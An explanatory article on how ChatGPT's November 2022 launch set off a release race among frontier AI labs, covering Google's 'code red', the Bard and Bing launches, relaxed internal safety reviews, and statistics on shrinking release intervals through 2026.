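# ChatGPT's launch and the shortening of frontier AI release cycles

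## Frontier AI labs and how they released models before ChatGPT

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022. Google's management responded with an internal "code red", rival companies rushed to release their own models, and over the next four years the time between major AI releases fell from many months to weeks. Observers disagree about the cause. Some think the companies that describe themselves as safety-focused set the pace, while others think those companies followed it or resisted it. Still others think computing power, money and new training methods would have led to much the same speed whatever any company chose. They disagree partly because people use "frontier", "release" and "safety-focused" in more than one sense. The rest of the disagreement is about how the companies behaved, beginning with their habits before ChatGPT.

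### Frontier models and how developers make them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when its developer releases it. The UK government adopted nearly the same definition for its 2023 AI summit. Because the standard is relative, a model that looks weak today could have been a frontier model in 2019. California's law instead sets a fixed threshold based on computation rather than capability. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original training run and later adjustments.

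Developers build such a model in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. They first collect and clean an enormous body of text and other data. They then run pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model.

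Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability p to the actual next word, its loss on that word is −log p, and the pretraining loss is the average over many words. Researchers often quote the exponential of that average, the perplexity. Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, described it as the number of options the model is effectively choosing among. The best version of Meena, a Google research chatbot, that relied on training alone had a perplexity of 10.2, so its average uncertainty was about that of a choice among ten equally likely words. Across eight versions of Meena, lower perplexity correlated closely with conversation that human raters found more sensible and more specific. Results like these gave developers a reason to keep spending on larger base models.

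A base model continues text, which is different from answering a question well, and later training closes much of that gap. In reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones, using either human preferences or tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants. Pretraining loss does not measure any of these gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since the beginning of 2025, improvements have come increasingly from these later stages and from extra computing when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came mainly from bigger pretraining runs.

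Finishing the training does not put a model in anyone's hands. The developer still has to join it to an interface, add filters, test the result and decide who may use it, and it can meanwhile use the model internally for as long as it likes. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the choices into six levels of access:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system;
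- staged release, in which access widens over a period of time;
- hosted access, where people type into a website or app that the developer runs;
- access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside programmers build products on a model that stays on the developer's servers;
- downloadable, where users hold their own copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training has set;
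- fully open, with the training data and the other components published too.

A developer can cut off a harmful user of a hosted model or an API. It cannot take back a download.

Because training and release are separate events, the release interval (the number of days between one release and the next) can shrink even if labs don't train models faster. A lab might release a model sooner after training it, or release several models built on one base model.

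### The labs

Google has the longest history in the field. Its researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's leading models, in 2017. It also owns DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010 and sold to Google in 2014. DeepMind and the Google Brain team were separate research groups until 2023, when Google merged them to form Google DeepMind. OpenAI began in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. A group of OpenAI staff left to start Anthropic in 2021. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has run a large AI research laboratory since 2013.

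Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek started the same year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists DeepSeek's V3.2 among current language systems, along with Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large.

### Which labs count as safety-focused

A safety-focused lab is an AI company that gives reducing the dangers of advanced AI as a founding purpose. Companies apply this label to themselves, and nobody audits it. Anthropic is the clearest example, having described itself from the start as "an AI safety and research company". DeepMind is harder to classify. Its founders spoke early about the risks of advanced AI, but their advertised aim was to "solve intelligence", and since 2014 the lab has belonged to a company with a much broader business. Google, Meta and xAI have all published safety commitments of some kind, but none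 of them gives safety as the reason it exists.

OpenAI's 2018 charter stated its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It was concerned that late-stage AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If another value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

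The promise in OpenAI's charter applied only when AGI was close, and only toward a rival OpenAI judged to be careful. It did not limit how fast OpenAI released models before then. In the same charter, OpenAI expressed concern about a race but also wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because it believed policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

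OpenAI was still citing the clause in early 2023, in a post on its plans for AGI. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the mission statement's wording year by year and found that the 2024 version had shrunk to a single sentence that didn't mention safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, linked the removal of the word "safely" to the company's restructuring into a for-profit. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safety-conscious competitor.

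Whether safety-focused labs set the pace of releases depends largely on whether OpenAI counts as one. If it does, ChatGPT's release is the best evidence that such labs drove the acceleration. If it does not, the evidence has to come mostly from Anthropic, which had not released a chatbot to the public at the time. The case for counting OpenAI is good for 2022, because the charter was in force and the changes of wording came later, but it is much weaker for 2026. An argument that classifies OpenAI as safety-focused when it launches something and as an ordinary company when it behaves badly, or the reverse, reaches its conclusion through its choice of labels.

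### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced a language model named GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but declined to release the full model. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model), and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said people might use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. The company released a paper and a much smaller model, about 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full weights. OpenAI was not sure the decision was right, and it knew that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many people could do so at first and to give the field time for discussion. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark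 were among the post's signatories, and they co-founded Anthropic with others two years later.

In May OpenAI named this approach "staged release", which meant publishing larger and larger versions of a model and pausing after each to study how people used it. A version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters came out that month, and one with 774 million followed in August. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. The AI company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had explicitly adopted a similar approach, though no law or agreement required it.

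OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, nine months after announcing it. Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field one complete test case. In the meantime, its research partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The score rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest, so the last step up seemed to add little danger. Another partner, a centre at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not know of every threat.

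Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release before moving to Hugging Face, noted that the staged release divided opinion but that some researchers still recommended the method. It is hard to tell what staging the release over nine months achieved. The absence of visible misuse could mean that the precaution worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. There is better evidence that other labs would copy such restraint, but it covers only a few months and a model that nobody was selling.

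In June 2020 OpenAI (2020) offered GPT-3 through an API, its first commercial product, in a private beta that outsiders had to apply to join. The company said that selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work, and that most organisations could not afford to run such large models themselves. It also argued that an API was safer than a download because OpenAI could watch for misuse and withdraw access. Developers had to pass a review before releasing an application to the public, and OpenAI considered open-ended uses, where anyone could generate large amounts of text from any prompt, especially prone to abuse.

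OpenAI's reasoning about caution changed along with its product. In 2019 it held back a model to learn about the model's risks. After two years of running the API, it reported that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, and that the misuse it saw often differed from what it had feared most. It added that basic safety research made its systems more useful commercially. A company does learn things from watching real users that it cannot learn in a laboratory, so this argument may not be a pretext. But it makes release itself a safety measure and gives no particular reason to wait.

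### Closed models at Google, open ones elsewhere

Solaiman plotted releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that developers restricted language models more often after GPT-2, especially large models from large companies. OpenAI was the most likely to limit access without closing it off entirely. Google and DeepMind were the most likely to keep a system fully closed, as DeepMind did with its language model Gopher. Meta, by contrast, made its OPT-175B language model downloadable. In August 2022, Meta (2022) also put a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, online as a live demonstration, arguing that researchers could not simulate every conversation in a laboratory. Volunteer groups such as EleutherAI published everything, including their training data. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Anthropic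 had an assistant named Claude but had not released it.

Google was cautious about chatbots at least as early as Meena. Adiwardana and Luong wrote in January 2020 that Google was not releasing a public demonstration because of safety and bias challenges, though it might share the model with researchers in the following months. In May 2021, Google announced Meena's successor, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), a far larger system. Google's *LaMDA* post warned that language models can absorb biases, mirror hateful speech and repeat misleading information, and that people can misuse even a carefully trained model. The company said the most important question was whether the technology adhered to its AI Principles, its own ethical rules.

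The worry was partly technical. The research paper *LaMDA* (2022) reported that making the model bigger improved the quality of its conversation but did less for its safety and factual grounding, meaning whether its statements rest on known sources. Google's researchers improved these more by training the model further on human-labelled examples and letting it consult a search system and a calculator. On that evidence, a larger LaMDA would have been a more fluent chatbot but not a proportionately more truthful one, a problem for a company whose main product is a search engine.

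According to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022), Google began opening an app with LaMDA demonstrations to small groups of Americans on 25 August 2022. Users had to request access, and the demonstrations were narrow. One let users name a place and explore it in imagination, another broke a goal into smaller tasks, and a third was meant to talk only about dogs, to test whether the model could stay on topic. When the app reached New Zealand that October, Google (2022) said that its testers had recently found more harmful outputs, including stereotypes based on gender and cultural background, and that its filters had reduced but not eliminated the risk. It invited users to mark each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue.

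## ChatGPT's launch, Google's "code red" and the rival releases of 2023

### How OpenAI decided to launch

OpenAI built ChatGPT mostly from existing models and methods. It started with a model from its GPT-3.5 series, the successor to GPT-3, that had finished training in early 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). It then used nearly the same training method as for InstructGPT, an earlier model that follows written instructions. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scored replies, and used reinforcement learning to steer the chatbot toward high-scoring ones. OpenAI described ChatGPT as a free "research preview" and warned that it sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers.

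ChatGPT grew out of work from December 2021, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), which drew on interviews with four OpenAI staff. The team liked the conversational interface of WebGPT, an OpenAI tool that searched the internet and wrote answers, and connected a similar one to GPT-3.5. About 50 friends and relatives tried the prototype, and one researcher recalled that roughly a tenth of them used it every day. The team considered narrowing it to a tool for meetings, writing or coding, but OpenAI co-founder John Schulman wanted to keep it general.

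Staff also disagreed about timing. GPT-4 was already in development, and some wanted to wait for it, or at least to launch something more polished. Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, a science model that made up research, after three days. Two of the researchers told The Verge that Schulman cast the deciding vote for an early launch, and that both he and Altman thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly. With two weeks of November left, most of the system existed, but nobody had tested it for security weaknesses. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and concentrated on red teaming, attacking the system to find its faults before outsiders did.

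Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, gave an account that put more emphasis on competition in a February 2023 column, which the blogger Tony (2023) reproduced in full in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* Three unnamed people with knowledge of OpenAI told Roose that the company had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. In mid-November an executive told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks instead. Some executives feared that rivals would release their own chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, and they expected feedback on an old model to help them improve the new one. Anthropic was in fact building a chatbot, and The Atlantic later reported that there had been rumours of it inside OpenAI.

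The two accounts are compatible, since Schulman could have wanted an early release for its own sake while others worried about competitors. Neither cites an internal document. Anonymous sources described the competitive motive, and employees described the public-spirited one when recalling their company's greatest success two years later. Either way, OpenAI already had a more capable model coming, so its choice in November was whether to launch a chatbot then or a few months later.

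Most OpenAI staff who answered an internal poll predicted that ChatGPT would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users. The Atlantic, quoted in Willison (2023), described a betting pool in which the highest guess for the first week was 100,000. It also reported that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise the launch had happened.

ChatGPT passed a million users within five days, by OpenAI's own count, and the company had to temporarily stop accepting new accounts. Estimates for the next few months are less certain. Two unnamed people told Roose that the chatbot had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day by early February 2023. Newspapers more often repeated the figure of 100 million monthly users. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, traced that figure to Similarweb, a company that estimates traffic from sources such as browser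 extensions, and thought 30 million was much more reliable. Even 30 million is 600 times the top of the range that most staff had predicted. OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, and The Information reported in July 2026 that the number was close to 1 billion.

Altman does not seem to have wanted rivals to notice how fast ChatGPT was growing. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tweeted in December that it had reached two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet, according to two people who saw the exchange.

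### Google's code red

Google's search engine and other websites had brought in $149 billion the year before, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might draw people away from them. But on 5 December, Carpenter (2022) judged in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution* that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had little to gain from rushing out early projects that could damage trust in the company, while Google's management was coming to the opposite conclusion.

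The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reported that Google's whole agenda changed in nine days, which would be by about 9 December, counting from ChatGPT's launch. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, then had to persuade the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior executives who were usually cautious about new products. The investigation drew on corporate documents and interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers. In a passage quoted by New Savanna (2023), the reporters wrote that fears of rogue chatbots and of legal and economic trouble had slowed the big technology companies, but that after ChatGPT "none of that mattered as much".

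The code red became public within three weeks of ChatGPT's launch. *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022) relayed a Times report of it on 21 December and noted that Google employees had raised concerns about ChatGPT at a company-wide meeting the week before. Li, in *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT*, likened the phrase to "all hands on deck". Google had reassigned people from its research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI prototypes and products until a conference in May. It is unclear from the reports whether moving Trust and Safety staff meant more or less checking of the new products.

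The Times had also seen a memo in which Google described the struggle to deploy advanced AI without harming users or society. One possible compromise was to limit a prototype to 500,000 users. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022), citing the same Times report, added that Google might give small groups early tools with lower safety standards and warn them that the output could be false or offensive.

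It is unclear who first used the phrase "code red". The Times attributed it to Google's management in December and to Pichai in January. According to Fortune (2023), Pichai later said the phrase had come from someone else but did not deny that it was used. OpenAI declared its own code red in December 2025.

In January 2023, The New York Times published the most detailed account of Google's plans, based on a slide presentation it had reviewed. Google intended to unveil more than 20 new products that year and demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features. Two unnamed people with knowledge of the plans supported the account. According to the slides, the Advanced Technology Review Council had met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch to go over products for the May conference.

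Few of the products named had much to do with conversation. They included an image generator, a shopping feature for trying on products, a wallpaper maker for Google's phones, a viewer for 3D shoes and several tools for programmers. They also included a third version of AI Test Kitchen, the app Google had been using to demonstrate LaMDA. Google is very unlikely to have invented all of these in two weeks, so the code red seems to have sped up existing projects more than it started new ones.

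Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had given up their daily roles in 2019. Two people with knowledge of the meetings told The New York Times that both came back in December, at Pichai's invitation, to review the company's AI strategy with its executives. The founders approved plans and suggested ways to put more chatbot features into search.

In the slides, Google named copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks. It prioritized accuracy, safety and getting rid of misinformation for the chatbot version of search. It set a lower bar for its other products, where it would try to curb hate, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them. Google planned to use a fast-track process called "Green Lane" to push the staff who check products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. It would also find ways for product teams to review their own work, and it would "recalibrate"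 the amount of risk it was willing to take. Based on figures OpenAI had published, Google found that its own tools were worse than OpenAI's at identifying hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content.

Altman responded on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

Jen Gennai, who directed Google's Responsible Innovation group, attended a meeting where Walker addressed the council. In a recording reviewed for The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, she told her staff that Walker had called AI "the company priority" and asked the executives to "get in line". She added that some of the executives had said they would maintain safety standards. The recording is only second-hand evidence of what Walker said.

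Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) described a meeting Gennai held with her group in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Google scores its products in several categories to decide whether they are ready for the public. Gennai said child safety still required 100%, but on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch, where staff might otherwise have aimed for 99%. Bloomberg did not explain how Google calculates the score, so it is hard to judge how large a concession this was. Still, Gennai, a manager responsible for AI ethics, was telling colleagues to expect lower standards for the sake of speed.

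### Bard and the new Bing

Google and Microsoft announced their chatbots a day apart. Pichai had promised investors that Google's latest AI would reach the public "very soon", and Google's announcement came the following week, according to *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023). Pichai introduced Bard on 6 February in *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023). The chatbot ran on a small version of LaMDA that needed less computing power. At first only "trusted testers" could use it, with wider access to follow "in the coming weeks".

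On 7 February Microsoft (2023) launched a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. Anyone could try a few sample queries, but full access was limited to a small group, and others could join a waiting list. Bing ran on an OpenAI model that Microsoft described as more powerful than ChatGPT, and in March Microsoft confirmed that the model was GPT-4. Some people were therefore using a version of GPT-4 about five weeks before OpenAI released it under its own name.

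Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, presented the launch of the new Bing as a contest. He promised to "move fast", according to *The 'Race Starts Today' in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing* (Goldman, 2023). He told The Verge that he hoped Google would come out and show it could dance, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance" (Fortune, 2023).

Microsoft's AI plans predated ChatGPT, though ChatGPT may have sped them up. The New York Times reported that Nadella saw OpenAI's newest model in the summer of 2022 and then pushed every product team to adopt AI. Around May 2022, Microsoft employees had written warnings that the technology behind a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Microsoft was already OpenAI's largest investor and was working with early access to GPT-4.

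Before the public could use Google's chatbot, Bard, a promotional video showed it wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken the first such image in 2004, before the Webb telescope's launch in 2021. On 8 February Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% and the company lost $100 billion in market value, Coulter and Bensinger reported for Reuters in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*. They also blamed a Google event that had failed to impress and a worry that the company was losing ground to Microsoft. If they were right, haste alone does not explain the fall, because investors were also reacting to Google's apparent slowness.

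That week, a Google employee told Fortune (2023) that the company had accelerated its AI projects and was "trying to respond super quickly". An investor quoted in the same article predicted that Google and Microsoft would race to release better models "every six months".

### What Google's staff said about Bard

Google asked employees to test Bard before releasing it to the public, and many disliked it. According to screenshots that Bloomberg obtained, one called it "a pathological liar" and another called it "cringe-worthy". One wrote that it regularly gave instructions for landing a plane that would lead to a crash. Another said its advice on scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". In February an employee posted a message that began "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself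 or got simple facts badly wrong.

Google managers tried to lower expectations for Bard. In early March, Mollman (2023) reported in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* that the executive in charge had described Bard to staff as "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search".

The most serious allegation is that Gennai removed a recommendation to block Bard's release from the formal risk review and played down the severity of the risks. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that she did so after two reviewers on her team made the recommendation in March. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms". In a statement to Bloomberg, she said that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited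 launch with extra guardrails and disclaimers.

Both sides agree that Gennai changed the reviewers' document and that Google then went ahead with Bard. They disagree about whether the changes made the risks look smaller or larger, and the reporters did not publish the two versions needed to resolve this.

Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called it an experiment. According to Gennai, the label also meant the reviewers no longer decided whether to launch.

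Google opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain on 21 March. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Google called it "an early experiment" and admitted that it could state false information confidently, giving the example of a wrong scientific name in Bard's list of houseplants. Google also limited the length of conversations to keep them on topic. In *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*, Prakash (2023) reported Pichai's warning that "things will go wrong".

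The staff complaints are good evidence that many people at Google thought Bard was unready when it launched, but weaker evidence that it was more dangerous than its competitors. OpenAI had admitted to similar faults in ChatGPT, and some Google employees told Bloomberg that Bard was the safer product. One former manager of Google's chatbot work saw "some positive changes" in the code red. Google had clearly become more willing to release a system with these faults. It had kept Meena from the public in 2020, and three people with knowledge of that decision told The New York Times that the company had considered Meena too risky.

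### From LLaMA to Gemini

Bard and Bing were the first of about a dozen notable launches that year.

| Date in 2023 | Company | Release | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Google | Bard (announcement) | Trusted testers |
| 7 February | Microsoft | New Bing | A limited group, with a waiting list |
| 24 February | Meta | LLaMA | Researchers who applied for the weights |
| 14 March | OpenAI | GPT-4 | Paying ChatGPT users; programmers on a waiting list |
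| 14 March | Anthropic | Claude | Businesses and programmers who applied |
| 16 March | Baidu | Ernie Bot | Invited users |
| 21 March | Google | Bard (opening) | People who signed up in the US and Britain |
| 10 May | Google | PaLM 2 | Bard users and programmers |
| 11 July | Anthropic | Claude 2 | The public in the US and Britain |
| 18 July | Meta | Llama 2 | Most people and companies, as a download |
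| Early November | xAI | Grok | A small group of testers |
| 6 December | Google | Gemini | Bard users, for the middle-sized version |

LLaMA was a family of language models that Meta made for researchers, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Meta planned to approve access to the weights case by case, but within about a week someone had leaked them online. In July, Meta chose to give up most of that control and released Llama 2 for commercial use as well as research.

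OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March after months of testing. The model could accept images as well as text, but image input was not available to the public at first. OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, hardware or training method, citing competition and safety. Anthropic opened Claude to businesses the same day. Both companies had working models before ChatGPT came out, so the shared release date is weak evidence of how fast either could build one.

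Baidu, the Chinese search company, presented Ernie Bot two days later using recorded rather than live demonstrations, and its shares fell. Reuters had reported Baidu's plan for a March launch before GPT-4 came out, so the date was not a reaction to it. Baidu opened the chatbot to the general public at the end of August, after the Chinese government approved it.

In March a Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, wrote in an email seen by The New York Times that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later. He thought the first company to introduce a product would win in the long run, and that the gap between first and second was sometimes "measured in weeks". Later that month more than 1,000 researchers and industry figures, including Musk, signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in developing powerful AI, but the leading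 companies kept releasing models.

On 20 April, Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind and put Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined Google DeepMind. In an interview with Time magazine three months earlier, Hassabis had urged AI developers to be more careful. Pichai expected the merger to speed up Google's progress because the two groups would pool their researchers and computing power.

At the May conference targeted by the code red, Google introduced a new language model, PaLM 2, and moved Bard onto it. Bard could now write code and handle images, and Google made it available in most of the world. Fortune (2023) described much of this as incremental, mostly keeping Google level with Microsoft and others. Google was still cautious about changing search, which brought in most of its revenue. Google also announced that it was training a larger model called Gemini.

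Google had reorganised itself in response to a threat to search, its main business, but by autumn that threat had barely materialised. In October, Fortune (2023) found that Bing had gained very little market share from its chatbot. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023) reported that Nadella now put the challenge to Google down to "exuberance".

Google announced Gemini on 6 December in three sizes and put the middle one, Gemini Pro, into Bard that day. Weise and Metz (2023) reported that Google demonstrated the largest, Gemini Ultra, before completing its customary safety testing. Google did not open Ultra to the public until February 2024.

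## How much the time between releases has shrunk

Google took about a year to get from its code red to Gemini. By autumn 2026 it was replacing flagship models much faster. Gemini 4 Argon became generally available on 13 October, according to Google's API changelog. From 15 December, nine weeks later, Google plans to send all requests for Argon to a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

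How much faster releases have become in general depends on what one counts. There are four common measures:

- The release interval within one lab shows whether that company has sped up. It depends heavily on which of the company's models count.
- The release interval across a group of labs shows how often customers, testers and regulators face something new. It can fall even if no company changes its pace, because more companies may have joined.
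- The time a model stays the best available shows how long a lead lasts. Minor updates affect it less, since most of them never take the lead, but it requires a way of ranking models.
- The gain in capability per release shows how much better each new model is. Without it, nobody can tell faster progress from the same progress cut into smaller pieces.

### Flagship releases since 2020

The simplest way to measure the time between releases is by the labs' own version numbers. The table lists the first model in each numbered generation from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with some of the versions that followed it.

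| Lab | First model of the generation | Release | Days since the previous generation | Some later versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | – | GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT (November 2022) |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 1,006 | GPT-4o (May 2024), o1 (December 2024), o3 (April 2025) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025), GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 392 | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) |
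| Anthropic | Claude | 14 March 2023 | – | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | 11 July 2023 | 119 | Claude 2.1 (November 2023) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 | 4 March 2024 | 237 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 22 May 2025 | 444 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Opus 4.8 (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 383 | Opus 5 (July 2026), Opus 5.5 (September 2026) |
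| Google | LaMDA, in Bard | 21 March 2023 | – | – |
| Google | PaLM 2 | 10 May 2023 | 50 | – |
| Google | Gemini | 6 December 2023 | 210 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 | 11 December 2024 | 371 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 342 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 329 | Gemini 4 Carbon (October 2026) |

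Release dates can differ by a few days between lists. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, dates Claude 3 Opus to 29 February 2024, four days before Anthropic announced it. Some models also reached users under a "preview" or "experimental" label before their official release.

Only OpenAI has clearly shortened the time between generations, and it still took more than a year to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6. Anthropic and Google both took longer to produce their latest generation than the ones they released in 2023. These gaps are weak evidence about the underlying technology because companies choose their own version numbers, but they do show that most of the extra releases come between generations. After GPT-5, OpenAI released five numbered successors (GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5) in 259 days, an average of one every 52 days.

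Anthropic's Opus models allow a closer comparison, because each one replaced a model in the same position in the company's range. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, 444 days after Claude 3 Opus, although Anthropic released stronger mid-sized models in the meantime. New versions of Opus then followed at intervals of 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days, ending with Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The first three of these intervals averaged 86 days and the last four averaged 57, so even at the faster pace Opus gets a new version only about every two months.

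A lab can also shorten its release interval by selling more kinds of model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. endoflife.date, a website that tracks the lifetimes of software, lists GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and new versions of Astra and Sol on 17 November. OpenAI's releases were therefore 19 days apart on average, but its most capable model, Astra, went 75 days without a new version. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI advertised as offering "near-Astra intelligence" at one-fifth of Astra's price, was useful to customers but did not advance the frontier.

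### Separating faster labs from more labs

The same arithmetic applies to a whole industry. Suppose there are N labs and each releases a model every d days. Together they make N/d releases a day, so the average interval across the industry is d/N. If the labs have different intervals, the combined interval D is

D = 1 / (1/d₁ + 1/d₂ + … + 1/d_N).

If one lab releases a model every 120 days and five more labs enter at the same pace, the average time between releases across the industry falls from 120 days to 20, even though no lab has sped up. If all six labs then halve their own intervals to 60 days, the industry average falls to 10 days. New labs shortened the average by a factor of six and faster releases by a factor of two, for a total factor of twelve.

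The best public figures for separating the two effects come from *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026), a newsletter article covering 67 releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Segreto counted flagship text and reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, but not image, video or embedding models. Models that a lab launched on the same day counted as one release. Across all seven labs combined, the average interval between releases was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's average interval fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same years.

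Segreto called the industry figure "largely a composition effect", meaning that it reflects more labs rather than faster ones. This is true of the current interval, since no single lab releases a flagship every eight days, but it is too strong as an explanation of the change since 2024. The industry interval fell from 29 days to 8, which raised the combined rate from about 12.6 releases a year to about 45.6, an increase of 33. OpenAI and Anthropic together went from about 6.7 releases a year to 23, accounting for roughly half of that increase. If the other five labs had stayed at their 2024 rate, these two would still have cut the industry interval to about 13 days. The other half came from some mixture of new entrants and older labs speeding up.

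Another widely shared figure avoids the problem by counting only OpenAI and Anthropic, which together released a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. It comes from an animation that spread on X on 22 September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese news article. The article did not name the animation's maker or list the models counted, but gave a total of 42 since ChatGPT, or 44 with the two that OpenAI released that day. The article's own recount found eight Anthropic flagships and six from OpenAI in the first 265 days of 2026, or one every 19 days.

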